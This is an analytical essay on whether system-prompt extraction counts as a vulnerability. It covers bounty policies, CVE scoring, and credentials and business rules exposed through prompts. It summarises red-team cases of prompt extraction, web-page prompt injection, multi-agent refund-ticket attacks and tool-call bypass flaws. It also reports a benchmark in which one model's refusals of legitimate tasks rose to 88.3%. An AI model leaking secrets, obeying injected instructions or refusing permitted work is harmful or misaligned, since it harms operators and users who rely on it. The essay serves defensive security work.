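None of these companies argues that only personal information deserves protection. Google's criteria put the extraction of a proprietary model's exact weights in scope because models often contain "sensitive intellectual property". A company could say the same of a long system prompt. The safety programme OpenAI launched in March (OpenAI, 2026) may cover such prompts under its category for proprietary information. That category includes model outputs that return "proprietary information related to reasoning", presumably the hidden working that a model produces before its answer,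 and "vulnerabilities that expose other OpenAI proprietary information".

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention system prompts. A prompt could count as "other" proprietary information if OpenAI considers it proprietary, but OpenAI requires a vulnerability that exposes such information, whereas for information about reasoning it is enough that the model returns it. This leaves open whether persuading a model to repeat its instructions is a vulnerability, so a researcher who has only a copy of ChatGPT's prompt has little basis for expecting a reward.

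### Unpaid reports and rejected reports

A company may refuse to pay for something it regards as a vulnerability. Under the November 2024 version of its AI bounty rules, Microsoft paid $12,000 to $30,000 for Critical flaws and $4,000 to $12,000 for Important ones, depending on the quality of the report. It paid nothing for Moderate or Low flaws, although it also classed these as vulnerabilities. A researcher whose unpaid report led to a fix could still receive public acknowledgement.

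The May 2026 version of Microsoft's bounty page lists attacks on the system prompt among "common low-severity or out-of-scope issues" that typically don't earn rewards. That page alone doesn't make clear whether Microsoft considers a leaked prompt a minor vulnerability or not a vulnerability at all, but the severity classification does.

Microsoft's reward amounts have changed since it launched the programme for Bing's AI features in October 2023. Microsoft (2023) cited the new severity classification as one of the steps that led to the programme. ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* reported that eligible examples included using prompts to make the chatbot reveal confidential information contained in its model weights. Even then, only Important and Critical flaws qualified for payment.

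Microsoft can also accept reports without calling them vulnerabilities. In The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 7.17.24* (2024), Microsoft's Andrew Paverd said the company's classification focused on security issues for the moment, but it planned to think more broadly. The current version has a section on harmful content, such as hate speech or election disinformation, which Microsoft may investigate but doesn't grade by severity. That section doesn't list prompt extraction.

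Payment doesn't imply a vulnerability either. OpenAI created its safety programme to pay for reports of serious misuse or safety problems, including ones that its security programme wouldn't count as vulnerabilities. The security programme runs on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounty programmes for many companies, and uses Bugcrowd's ratings as a starting point. Bugcrowd (2016) rates common flaws from P1, the most serious, to P5. OpenAI calls P5 reports informational and doesn't pay for them.

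Those ratings are only a baseline. Bugcrowd leaves the final priority to the company that runs the programme, and warns that a low rating doesn't make a flaw insignificant, because attackers can combine several small flaws into a serious attack. Its general explanation of the scheme doesn't discuss system prompts. In December 2023, when Bugcrowd added ratings for language models, its *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* gave P2 to models with more functions, permissions or autonomy than the developer intended. Bugcrowd noted that an attacker could use such a flaw to make a model reveal sensitive data, including its source code. But the P2 rating is for the excessive powers, and a chatbot without them can still repeat its system prompt.

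0DIN, which pays researchers for flaws in other companies' models and applications, counts extraction as a security problem. 0DIN's *Security boundary* rates prompt extraction as Low severity. It acknowledges that prompts aren't always confidential, but says that some developers treat them as proprietary and that companies may want to protect a competitive advantage or sensitive configurations. 0DIN rates prompt injection from Low to High because the result can range from a strange reply to a serious breach.

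The prices differ even more than the severities. In a copy from June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $15,000 for a model's weights and $100 for its system prompt, although its own price scale starts at $500. Its section on applications offers $1,000 to $5,000 for making an application disclose data it shouldn't, such as emails, files or API keys (passwords that one program uses to access another). A researcher who found a working API key in a prompt would presumably earn more by reporting it under that section.

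Probably no one could collect the $100, because 0DIN marks prompt extraction "N/A" for all 42 entries in its list of models, including the catch-all "Other Models". 0DIN doesn't define "N/A", but in two entries it seems to mean that there is no secret to find. The entry for Cohere's Command R follows "N/A" with a link to Cohere's public documentation on preambles, its name for system prompts. The entry for BLOOM, whose weights anyone can download, also marks the disclosure of weights "N/A".

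That reading doesn't fit the whole list. Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, are finished products whose developers presumably give them hidden instructions. For these, "N/A" more likely means that 0DIN doesn't want the reports. 0DIN describes prompt extraction as a low-severity flaw and sets a price for it, but names no model for which it will pay.

### How many vendors have a rule

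Most AI companies are less explicit than these four. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies from nine AI product categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and standard security contact files for each company's policy, and found 168 documents. They then used archived copies to track how policies that mentioned AI had changed since 2018.

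About 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. About 40% ran a bounty programme, and another 16% accepted reports under a formal policy but didn't pay for them. Eight companies sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel, such as a safety email address or a form in the product. These companies want to hear about a problem even if they don't consider it a vulnerability.

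Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies put particular kinds of AI flaw in or out of scope. Some of their counts follow.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
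| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors seem to prefer to define a vulnerability by which protection fails. They always accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, whether or not a language model was involved, and often rejected jailbreaks and false statements. The most common reasons they gave for exclusions were a lack of demonstrable impact (eight cases) and expected model behaviour (seven). Five said the behaviour couldn't be reproduced reliably, and two said they couldn't patch it.

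The tables have no separate row for prompt extraction. Piao and colleagues could have counted a policy that mentioned it under information disclosure, prompt injection or another heading. Their review of research cites a paper on prompt leaking together with work on extracting models, but that doesn't show how they sorted the policies. The nine policies that accept model extraction are therefore not evidence that vendors accept prompt extraction, especially as vendors value model weights much more highly than prompts.

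The study does mention prompt extraction in its history of the policies, where it reports that four vendors wrote exclusions in 2023 for categories "such as model prompt extraction or off-topic chatbot responses". Piao and colleagues don't name the four vendors or say how many of them excluded prompt extraction in particular. Google's conditional rule of October 2023 may be one of these exclusions.

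A company may accept a report about a type of vulnerability that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities. According to Piao and colleagues, Bugcrowd and HackerOne, another large bounty platform, have added OWASP's list for language models to the categories that researchers can choose from when they submit a report. A researcher can therefore file a report under one of these categories without knowing whether the company considers it in scope.

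The sample also leaves out many of the companies with most at stake. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that it omits businesses that only add a chatbot to their website or put ready-made AI components in an existing product. Larkfield Bank would be one of these. The bank writes its own prompt, so it has to decide for itself whether that prompt is secret, even if Microsoft decides that Microsoft's prompts aren't.

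### Public records of vulnerabilities

CVE-2024-5184, the email-assistant case mentioned earlier, seems at first to treat a disclosed prompt as a vulnerability. It affects EmailGPT, a browser extension and online service that helps people write messages in Gmail. *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* (Alshehri, 2024) reported that an attacker could make EmailGPT leak its "standard hard-coded system prompts", carry out unwanted instructions, or both.

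The CVE record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2024), is titled "Prompt Injection in EmailGPT" and lists the flaw under a general category for injection. So the named vulnerability is the injection, and disclosure of the prompt is one of its results. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses the same description in *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024).

The scores better support the idea that disclosure is the harm. Synopsys, which assigned the CVE number, gave the flaw 6.5 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1. The GCVE record lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. The CVSS formula gives a score of zero to a flaw that affects none of these, so the whole 6.5 depends on what the attacker can read. The description specifically names only the system prompts, although according to the description the service will also provide "the requested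 data" in response to a request for harmful information. It doesn't mention a password or anyone's messages in the prompts.

A rating of no impact on integrity is odd for a flaw that lets an attacker take over the service's logic. Other scores for the same flaw rest on different assumptions. Synopsys gave it 8.5 under the newer version 4.0 by also counting serious harm to connected systems. NVD analysts gave it 9.1 by assuming that an attacker could act from anywhere on the internet and severely disrupt the service, which the description doesn't mention. The entry is decent evidence that professionals will give a prompt leak a high confidentiality rating, but poor evidence that the rating is right. Synopsys, which gave the two lower scores, had also published the advisory announcing the flaw.

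A more specific category, CWE-1427 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, now covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from developers' instructions. A product can have this weakness without disclosing anything. One of the 19 vulnerabilities listed, from August 2026, is a prompt injection that bypasses the consent step in an Amazon tool for running shell commands.

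The Open WebUI entry is closer to a case where disclosure itself is the flaw, because the software sent administrators' prompts to ordinary users without any injection. But the entry also records a failed permission check, which would be worth fixing whatever the prompts contained. A researcher who found the same flaw in a Microsoft service would have to base the report on that check, because Microsoft gives the disclosed prompts no weight under its current classification.

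## Credentials and personal data stored in a prompt

Disclosure is most clearly harmful when a prompt contains a working credential, which is information a system accepts as proof that someone may use it. Credentials include passwords, API keys, and the user tokens that a service issues after a person logs in so that software can act for them. A database connection string gives a database's address and often contains a username and password.

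Both sides of the dispute agree that credentials don't belong in a prompt, but they describe the problem differently. OWASP argues that the fundamental risk is storing the password there, not the model disclosing it. This view points to the right fix but understates the effect of disclosure. Moving the password is enough if nobody has read it, but once a stranger has, the company also has to cancel it and find out whether anyone has used it.

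### How credentials get into prompts

The most obvious reason credentials end up in prompts is convenience. Suppose Larkfield Bank wants its chatbot to give customers directions to a branch, and the map service requires an API key with every request. A developer could write a small program that holds the key, but it is quicker to paste the key into the prompt and tell the model to include it when it asks for a route. The prototype works, and nobody goes back to change it. Tanner (2025), in *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM07*, lists this among the causes of leaks, explaining that developers use prompts as handy storage for configuration and then put them into production without review.

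*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* describes a popular travel-planning application whose prompt contained a key for Amap, a Chinese map service, so that the model could plan routes. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported it. Many of the other developers who replied to the researchers were surprised that users could extract a prompt, so some may put keys in prompts because they believe the prompts are private.

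Credentials also reach the model through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 skills and found 107 with credentials written into their files. Debugging output was a more common problem, affecting 352 skills. A developer prints a token to check that a login works and forgets to remove that line, and the agent's software then passes everything the skill prints to the model. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from a different marketplace and estimated that 283 made agents pass secrets such as API keys through the model's input. A skill's secrets end up in the same sequence of tokens as the system prompt, where a user can ask the model for them.

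Users also paste keys into their prompts. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 34 different real keys that users had typed into conversations with a chatbot, and some were still in use.

### How often deployed prompts contain them

The best evidence comes from the same study as the Amap case. The researchers tested 1,200 applications on six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze, and extracted prompts from 1,064. They found "access secrets" in 1.6% of these, or about 17 applications. That category covers private web addresses and system identifiers as well as API keys, so fewer prompts probably contained a usable key.

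When the researchers couldn't ask a developer to confirm a prompt, they relied on consistent answers from the model in at least seven of ten attempts, then a review by two people. Answers that agree in meaning are decent evidence that a rule is genuine, but weak evidence that every character of a key is correct.

The rate may also differ at a company like Larkfield Bank. The platforms in the study let people assemble applications from ready-made parts, often for a hobby or a small business. A bank's developers handle more valuable credentials, but more colleagues check their work.

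Beyond this study, most public examples are constructed demonstrations. A well-known one is the passphrase in HiddenLayer's *New Google Gemini Vulnerability Enabling Profound Misuse* (2024), which the researchers invented for their test and which didn't open anything. Gemini Pro copied the passphrase exactly in a list of instructions, but only that item clearly came from the prompt. The model made up most of the other text, which consisted of generic instructions such as one to obey the law. Google told SC Media that it had no evidence of attackers using the reported flaws to harm Gemini users.

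Vendors' examples are often invented as well. Tanner, whose employer sells security testing, lists "real-world examples", including a support chatbot with a payment key in its prompt. The chatbot example names no company, and Tanner introduces the examples as realistic scenarios based on known attack patterns.

Tests with planted secrets can still show whether a model will keep a secret when told to. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of all 363 models in a catalogue and ordered the models never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, obtained the code from 296 of them. Another 50 kept it, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 17 couldn't be tested. The study counted only exact copies, so it is much stronger evidence about passwords than a measure of similar meaning would be.

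The newest models therefore seem better at keeping secrets, although the researchers warn that an untried technique might work on them. Models might also guard a real password more carefully than a code with no stated purpose, but the study didn't test this. Neither possibility is a good reason to put a bank password in a prompt when there is a safer place for it.

### One prompt with two keys

Suppose a customer extracts two keys from Larkfield Bank's prompt. The first is for a public map service, and the bank has restricted it to 1,000 route lookups a day. Anyone with the second can read the bank's customer database from anywhere on the internet.

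| | Map key | Database key |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | Route lookups, up to 1,000 a day | Every customer's name, address and balance |
| Likely worst result | A stranger uses up the day's lookups, and the chatbot can't give directions until tomorrow | A stranger copies the records of every customer |
| Urgency | The bank can replace the key during normal working hours | The bank must cancel the key immediately and check the database's logs for unfamiliar use |

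The customer obtained both keys in the same reply, so the difference in severity comes from what each key opens, not how it was extracted. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* makes the same point with its random code. Leaking an unexplained string shows only that the model disobeyed an instruction. If the string were an API key, a stranger could run up charges on the owner's account, and if it opened a customer database, the leak could lead to a data breach.

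The severity of a leaked key depends as much on its restrictions as on the service it belongs to. Without the daily limit, a stranger could run up a large bill for Larkfield Bank with the map service. If the database accepted connections only from the bank's network, an outsider with the key would first have to get into that network. Both keys might count as sensitive information under Google's test, but the test doesn't rate which leak is worse. Alibaba and Baidu classed the prompt leaks that researchers reported to them as medium-severity vulnerabilities. That rating is probably too high for most prompts and too low for one containing the database key.

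Because the customer already has a copy of the key, the bank has to revoke the key, which means telling the database to stop accepting it. Ordering the model more firmly to keep its prompt private, filtering its replies, or deleting the key from the prompt wouldn't affect the customer's copy. Chen and colleagues found that after developers had removed exposed credentials from 107 skills, the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

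A key in a prompt can also spread within the company. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) describes how software copies the key into conversation histories, logs, an agent's stored memory and error messages. Revoking the key makes all of these copies useless. But the bank must keep the new key out of the prompt, or the next person to extract the prompt will get it.

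### Keeping keys away from the model

It is safer to let ordinary code hold the key and call the map service. When a customer asks for directions, the model writes a request such as get_route(home, branch). The bank's software checks that the request is allowed, fetches the key from protected storage and sends both to the map service. The model receives only the route. A customer who extracts the prompt can learn that get_route exists but won't find the key in it.

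Microsoft (2026) lists credentials written into an agent's settings as a risk for companies that build agents with its Copilot Studio tool, and advises them to store credentials in Azure Key Vault. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on a product sold by their employer, Corvic AI, in which code written by an agent can name a connection, such as one to GitHub, but never receives the key. A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that made it couldn't find the key in its own settings, in the usual files or in the request it had prepared. Unrelated websites didn't receive the key.

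All 16 checks passed, but the test was small and run by the product's own makers. They also report that one connection failed because the service required its key in a different part of the request, though nothing leaked.

A powerful key is still dangerous in this design. If the hidden database key can read every record and the model can request any record, an attacker can try to get the model to request them without seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk of a connection with too much power at 20 out of 25 without their product and 15 with it. These scores are their own judgement, but a small reduction makes sense because moving a key doesn't change what it can do. The bank also has to limit the key to the records the chatbot needs and check each request in its own software.

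A developer could instead let the model hold the credentials and trust it to use them only where appropriate. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested agents against phishing, which imitates a trusted site or person to obtain a login. Every model gave away sensitive information. When the agents had explicit instructions to log in, leak rates ranged from 19.9% to 76.7%. When they worked more independently, Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its rate of refusing legitimate tasks rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. If code sends the key to only one fixed address, the developer doesn't have to rely on the model to judge where it should go.

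### Personal data in the prompt

Personal data usually gets into a prompt through a template, a text with blanks that software fills in for each session. When a customer called Amina logs in, for example, Larkfield Bank's software might add her name and a balance of $2,300 to the prompt so the chatbot can answer questions about her account. If she extracts the prompt, she learns what she is entitled to know and could already see on the bank's website, so confidentiality isn't breached. It might be if the software had also inserted an internal note that she was under investigation for fraud.

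If Amina instead finds the balance of another customer, Tom, the bank has a serious flaw. The software may have looked up the wrong account or reused a prompt from Tom's session. The flaw would exist even if the model never repeated Tom's balance, because his data should not have been in Amina's session. Microsoft makes a similar distinction when it rejects reports of extracted system prompts but accepts reports of another user's input. A tester can check for this flaw by putting a distinctive name in one test account and looking for it in another. The bank should fix the code that selects the account, because better instructions to the model would not remove Tom's data from Amina's session.

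A tool can also give the user another person's data, even if that data was never in the prompt. Tenable (2025) built a demonstration customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, gave it restrictive instructions and access to company and customer data, and used a simple prompt injection to make it leak sensitive data. In such a case, the tester should report that the agent could fetch records the user had no right to see. It makes little difference whether the tester also obtained the system prompt.

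Some prompts contain personal data about their developers, which any user can extract. The study of 1,200 applications found names, email addresses, phone numbers or home addresses in 2.9% of the leaked prompts, or about 31 applications. Some developers removed these details after hearing from the researchers. Removal prevents further disclosure, but developers can't revoke a leaked home address the way they can revoke a key.

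### Retrieved documents

Many products search a collection of documents and place relevant passages in the model's input beside the instructions. The same study found content from such collections, including private documents, in 4.7% of the leaked prompts, or about 50 applications. Whether this is a security problem depends on who is allowed to read the document. It isn't one if a customer extracts Larkfield Bank's published list of fees, but it is if the customer extracts the bank's staff guide to investigating fraud.

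The bank should apply the customer's permissions during the search, before any passage reaches the model. If it lets the model decide what to reveal, the staff guide's only protection is an instruction not to quote it.

Testers may need to check the data a product sends to the user's browser as well as the model's replies. If the product sends a retrieved passage to the browser in the background, the user can read it there even if the chatbot never mentions it. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025), a study of leaks from the files that people attach to custom GPTs, examined the GPT Store's listings and recorded the data that 1,466 GPTs exchanged with the user's client.

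## Business rules and permissions written into a prompt

A stranger who finds a working password in a prompt can use it, but may not be able to do anything with a business rule. That depends on whether the prompt just describes the rule or is the only thing enforcing it.

### The transfer limit

If Larkfield Bank's server adds up each customer's transfers for the day and rejects any that would take the total over $5,000, the prompt merely describes the limit, and reading it doesn't help a customer get around it.

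If the server carries out every transfer the model requests, only the model enforces the limit. The flaw is then missing authorisation, because the server doesn't check whether this customer may make this transfer.

A customer can run into this flaw by accident, without having read the prompt or knowing that there is a limit. For example, they might send $3,000 in the morning, then open a new conversation in the afternoon and send another $3,000. Unless the bank's software includes the morning's transfer in the model's input, the model will compare only the second $3,000 with the $5,000 limit and approve it, bringing the total to $6,000.

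A tester can't tell which design the bank uses from the chatbot's refusal alone. If the model refuses and never calls send_transfer, the server never receives a request to allow or reject. The tester can try to persuade the model to make the call or, more reliably, get the bank's permission to send the call to the server directly. To confirm that a transfer succeeded, the tester has to check the balance of a test account, because the model can report success without moving any money.

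Attackers can sometimes bypass the model too. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes CoreBreak, a group of flaws in which software for running agents (products whose model can act through other software) ran tool calls without checking that a model had produced them. An authenticated user of Amazon's service could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the service would run it without calling the model. If Larkfield Bank had used that service, a limit on the bank's server would still have applied, but with the limit only in the prompt, anyone able to send such requests could have moved $6,000 without any model processing the rule.

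Amazon had fixed its managed service by the end of July 2026, and trackr.live's *CoreBreak* found no public evidence that attackers had used any of the flaws.

One of the CoreBreak flaws also shows that a rule enforced in software can fail. Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer require a person's approval before certain tools run. According to trackr.live, the kit didn't check that the tool and its inputs matched what the person had approved. At Larkfield Bank, an attacker who could tamper with the session's history might have used a customer's approval of a $50 transfer to send $5,000. Google fixed the flaw in July 2026.

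### Roles, discounts and refunds

The same test works for other rules, but knowing some of them gives a reader an advantage even when software enforces them. The first rule below is adapted from OWASP's entry, and the others are invented.

| Rule in the prompt | What the software should check | What a reader gains if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators may edit any user's record | The role attached to the person's login | Learns that an administrator's account is worth stealing |
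| Offer up to 15% off to customers who threaten to leave | The size of the discount at checkout | Knows how to get the full 15% |
| Refund purchases within 30 days | The date and price of the purchase | Nothing, if the shop publishes the policy |
| Refund items under $30 without asking for them back | The price and the customer's earlier claims | Knows which false claims are easiest to make |

OWASP warns that an attacker who learns what administrators can do might look for a way to gain their powers. Reading about those powers in the prompt doesn't grant them if the software takes each person's role from their login. Letting the model infer the role from the conversation is dangerous. Marvin von Hagen obtained Sydney's instructions by posing as a developer at OpenAI, and a bank customer could just as easily claim to be a branch manager.

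OWASP recommends splitting tasks that need different levels of access between separate agents, each with only the privileges it needs. The customer chatbot then has no function for editing other people's records, so it doesn't matter who the user claims to be. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also prefers this kind of protection. It calls filters against prompt injection a "soft" defence because they can't block every attack, and removing unnecessary tools and permissions a "hard" one. For example, an agent that reads email to prepare for meetings doesn't need a function that writes email.

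The discount rule is less clear-cut. If the checkout rejects anything above 15%, nobody can talk the chatbot into giving 40%, and no authorisation check is missing. But the shop meant the offer for customers who were about to leave, and now anyone who has read the rule can pretend to be one. The software can't check whether a threat to leave is sincere. The shop loses some revenue, which may be more of a sales problem than a security problem. It could avoid this by choosing the customers itself, for instance those who haven't ordered for a year.

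Refund rules can also depend on what a customer claims. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack on a sample application that Amazon provides for teaching. In the application, one agent supervises three others that advise on energy use. The solar panel agent was supposed to create support tickets only for panel problems it couldn't resolve automatically. When the researchers reported a made-up hardware failure, it created a ticket asking for 1,000 free credits and a refund of 20,000.

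Unit 42 describes the ticket as issuing the refund, but the demonstration doesn't show a payment. If an employee or a billing system checks each ticket against the customer's purchases, the attacker has only wasted some staff time. If the company pays automatically, it is missing that check. The researchers found no flaw in Amazon's platform. They had left its built-in filter for prompt attacks off, and turning it on stopped the attack.

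### Fraud thresholds

A fraud threshold is the hardest case for the enforcement test, because knowing it can help a criminal even if the software applies it perfectly. Suppose Larkfield Bank's server holds any transfer of more than $3,000 to a new recipient until an employee reviews it. A thief who has stolen Amina's login and doesn't know this rule might try to send $5,000 at once. The server holds the transfer, and an employee phones Amina. A thief who has read the rule sends $2,900 and then $2,100, which reaches the $5,000 daily limit without triggering a review.

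Customers can safely discover the transfer limit by trial and error, but a thief who tests the fraud threshold on Amina's account risks alerting the bank and losing access. The thief could test it on their own account instead, but that takes longer and leaves records that could identify them. Finding the threshold in a prompt avoids most of this delay and risk.

Any fraud rule has to let ordinary transfers through, so some thefts will always get through too. Someone who thinks disclosure never matters could reply that the bank's rule is badly designed, and that the server should add up the day's transfers to each new recipient so that $2,900 followed by $2,100 triggers a review. That would help, but a thief who knows the new rule can use two recipients or wait until the next day.

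A public threshold can still be useful. US law has long required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and anyone can look up that figure. The law also makes it a crime to split up transactions to avoid a report, and banks watch for people who do. Lawmakers needed this second control because people who know a threshold try to stay below it, and the reporting rule works partly because the control exists.

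A bank has good reason to keep its fraud thresholds confidential. If a tester extracts one, the disclosure itself is worth reporting even though no authorisation check is missing. The potential harm depends on the bank's other defences. For example, if the server also holds transfers from unfamiliar devices, a thief might gain nothing from knowing the threshold.

The fix is easy, because the chatbot doesn't need to know the threshold. The server can apply the rule and tell the model only that the transfer is under review. The bank can also lower the threshold to $2,000, which would catch both of the thief's transfers but delay more honest customers. It should remove the old figure from the prompt and not add the new one.

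### What tool definitions reveal

Larkfield Bank's prompt contains the definition `send_transfer(from_account, to_account, amount)`. An attacker who reads it learns that the chatbot can move money and that the model fills in the account the money comes from. The attacker might then ask the chatbot to send money from Tom's account. If the server checks that the sending account belongs to the logged-in customer, reading the definition has only saved the attacker some experimenting. If it doesn't, the attacker has learned of a function that can empty Tom's account.

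Unit 42 demonstrated a flaw of this kind in 2025 by building an investment assistant with invented customer data and trying nine attacks on it. Three of the attacks revealed only which agents the assistant had, what instructions they followed and which tools they could use. In another, the researchers asked for a different user's transaction by its number, and the tool returned the record because the software behind it didn't check who was asking.

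Someone who had never seen the tool's definition could have carried out this attack and received the same record just by asking for a transaction by number. Unit 42 lists stricter prompts among the remedies for the other eight attacks, but for this one it recommends only that developers test the tool itself for flaws.

Attackers often need only a paraphrase of a tool's definition, because the model translates a plain-English request into the correct function call. The supervising agent in Amazon's sample application had instructions not to reveal its tools or the names of the other agents. The researchers asked for a general description of what each agent could do, which gave them enough to direct requests to the right one. The agent for peak energy use went further and described each tool's purpose, inputs and outputs.

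Unit 42 argues that even a limited leak can lead to something worse, because the attack on Amazon's sample obtained the instructions, then the tool definitions, and then a false refund ticket. This is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't include an attempt to create the ticket without the earlier steps. A customer might have got the same ticket without the leak, by complaining about a broken solar panel.

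An exact definition is more useful to someone who can't converse with the agent. In another of the 2025 attacks, the researchers put instructions on a web page that the assistant would read on a victim's behalf. The instructions told the assistant to summarise the victim's conversation and send the summary to the attacker's website. The instructions also named the tool and the structure of the request, because Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew both. An attacker who writes such a page can't rephrase the request when the agent misunderstands it, so precise names probably help. CoreBreak attackers also benefited from knowing a tool's name and inputs, because in Amazon's case they wrote the call themselves.

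In both attacks, the definition helped the attacker exploit a different flaw. A company can't count on keeping the definition private. According to The Hacker News, what the agent could already do limited the damage a CoreBreak attacker could do. A company can therefore reduce the damage by giving its agents less powerful tools, whether or not attackers know what the tools are called.

Prompts and tool definitions can also contain internal addresses. A stranger on the internet normally can't connect to a server inside Larkfield Bank's network, so its address alone is of little use. It becomes useful if the chatbot has a tool that can fetch any web page, because the stranger can ask the chatbot to visit the address. In Unit 42's investment assistant, a tool for reading news had unrestricted network access, and the researchers used it to reach a private server. An attacker could also use such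 a tool to search the network for servers, and a leaked address would shorten that search. The developer should restrict which addresses the tool can reach.

Some internal addresses are already public. Cloud providers document the address of their metadata service, which gives programs on a rented machine information about that machine and often temporary credentials. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs found a way to steal such credentials from Amazon's AgentCore with a single prompt. The default permissions were so broad that the credentials also gave access to other agents' source code and stored conversations. Amazon moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service by February 2026 but didn't deal with the excessive permissions until September. Hiding internal addresses from users wouldn't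 have prevented this attack.

OWASP gives a similar example in which a prompt names the type of database a tool uses. It says an attacker could use this to plan an SQL injection, in which user input becomes part of a database command. Knowing the type saves a few attempts, but the attack works only if the software handles input unsafely. Attackers can also learn about the database in other ways, such as from its error messages.

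### Reading a prompt and changing it

Extracting a prompt copies it but doesn't change it. If a customer tells Larkfield Bank's chatbot that the daily limit is now $50,000, the model might respond as if that were true, but only in that customer's conversation, because each new conversation starts with the bank's original prompt.

Published advice sometimes blurs this distinction. *LLM System Prompt Leakage*, by Cobalt, a company that sells security testing, describes a financial application with transaction limits in its prompt. It claims that an attacker with access to the prompt "can change these values" and then make larger transactions, but reading a prompt doesn't let anyone change it. Cobalt also presents a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, as a real case of prompt leakage. But the attacker got past the login by changing lower-case letters in a web address to capitals,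 which doesn't involve extracting a prompt. OWASP is also imprecise when it writes that prompt injections "can alter the system prompt", since an injection normally changes what the model does with the prompt without changing the stored text.

An attacker who can change the stored prompt can affect every user. They could add a line to Larkfield Bank's prompt telling customers that their loan repayments now go to a new account, which the attacker controls. A $400 transfer to that account is well within the daily limit, so the server's checks would not block it. This is a serious failure of integrity even if the bank has published its prompt, because customers rely on the chatbot to follow the bank's instructions.

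*How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, a report by the security start-up CodeWall, drew attention to this risk in March 2026. McKinsey, a consulting firm, has an internal assistant called Lilli for its more than 43,000 employees. According to the report, an AI agent built by CodeWall gained read and write access to Lilli's entire production database within two hours. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses at which software accepts requests), 22 of which didn't require a login. One of these saved users' searches to the database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into a database command. The agent noticed those names in error messages and used them for an SQL injection.

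CodeWall reported finding 95 configurations that showed how McKinsey had instructed its models and which guardrails it used. It also reported that its agent could write to the database that held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have replaced them with a single command. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any prompts.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that a researcher reported a vulnerability and that McKinsey fixed it within hours. It also says that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention prompts or say whether the flaw allowed anyone to change data.

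The claim that the prompts were writable therefore rests on CodeWall's account. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, they could have corrected a false claim about the prompts, but this too rests on Price's word, and he was looking for customers for the agent. Michael D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall didn't publish the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can't check each step. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, adds that CodeWall gave no evidence of what its access permitted. This matters for the prompts because an SQL injection that can read a database can't always write to it.

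Some coverage went further than CodeWall had. A security director quoted by The Stack referred to "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall reported 95 configurations of prompts and models, and didn't say it had tested whether each one could be changed.

If CodeWall is right, being able to change Lilli's prompts was far more serious than being able to read them. An attacker could have made the assistant give thousands of consultants subtly wrong financial advice, and the consultants would have had little reason to doubt their own firm's tool. But gaining that access didn't require questioning the model. D'Angelo, whose company, Promptfoo, makes tools for testing AI applications, says the access came through ordinary software flaws and only the effect on the model's behaviour was specific to AI. A tester should report the missing login and the SQL injection as the flaws, and control over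 the prompts as part of the harm those flaws could cause.

A company can limit that harm by letting the chatbot's database account read prompts but not change them. Only the software that developers use to release new versions needs write permission. CodeWall warned that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", but the independent commentary calls this too absolute, because a database can record changes and a company can keep earlier versions. Larkfield Bank could also store an approved copy of its prompt elsewhere and have a program compare it with the live prompt every few minutes.

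## Whether knowing the filtering rules helps an attacker

Larkfield Bank can move its transfer limit out of the prompt and into its payment system, but it has to leave most filtering rules to a language model. Suppose the prompt also says, "Don't explain in detail how scams work, unless the customer is preparing a talk for a school or community group." If reading that rule helps someone bypass it, disclosing the prompt does harm that no better control would have prevented. This is the best argument for treating an extracted prompt as a finding in its own right.

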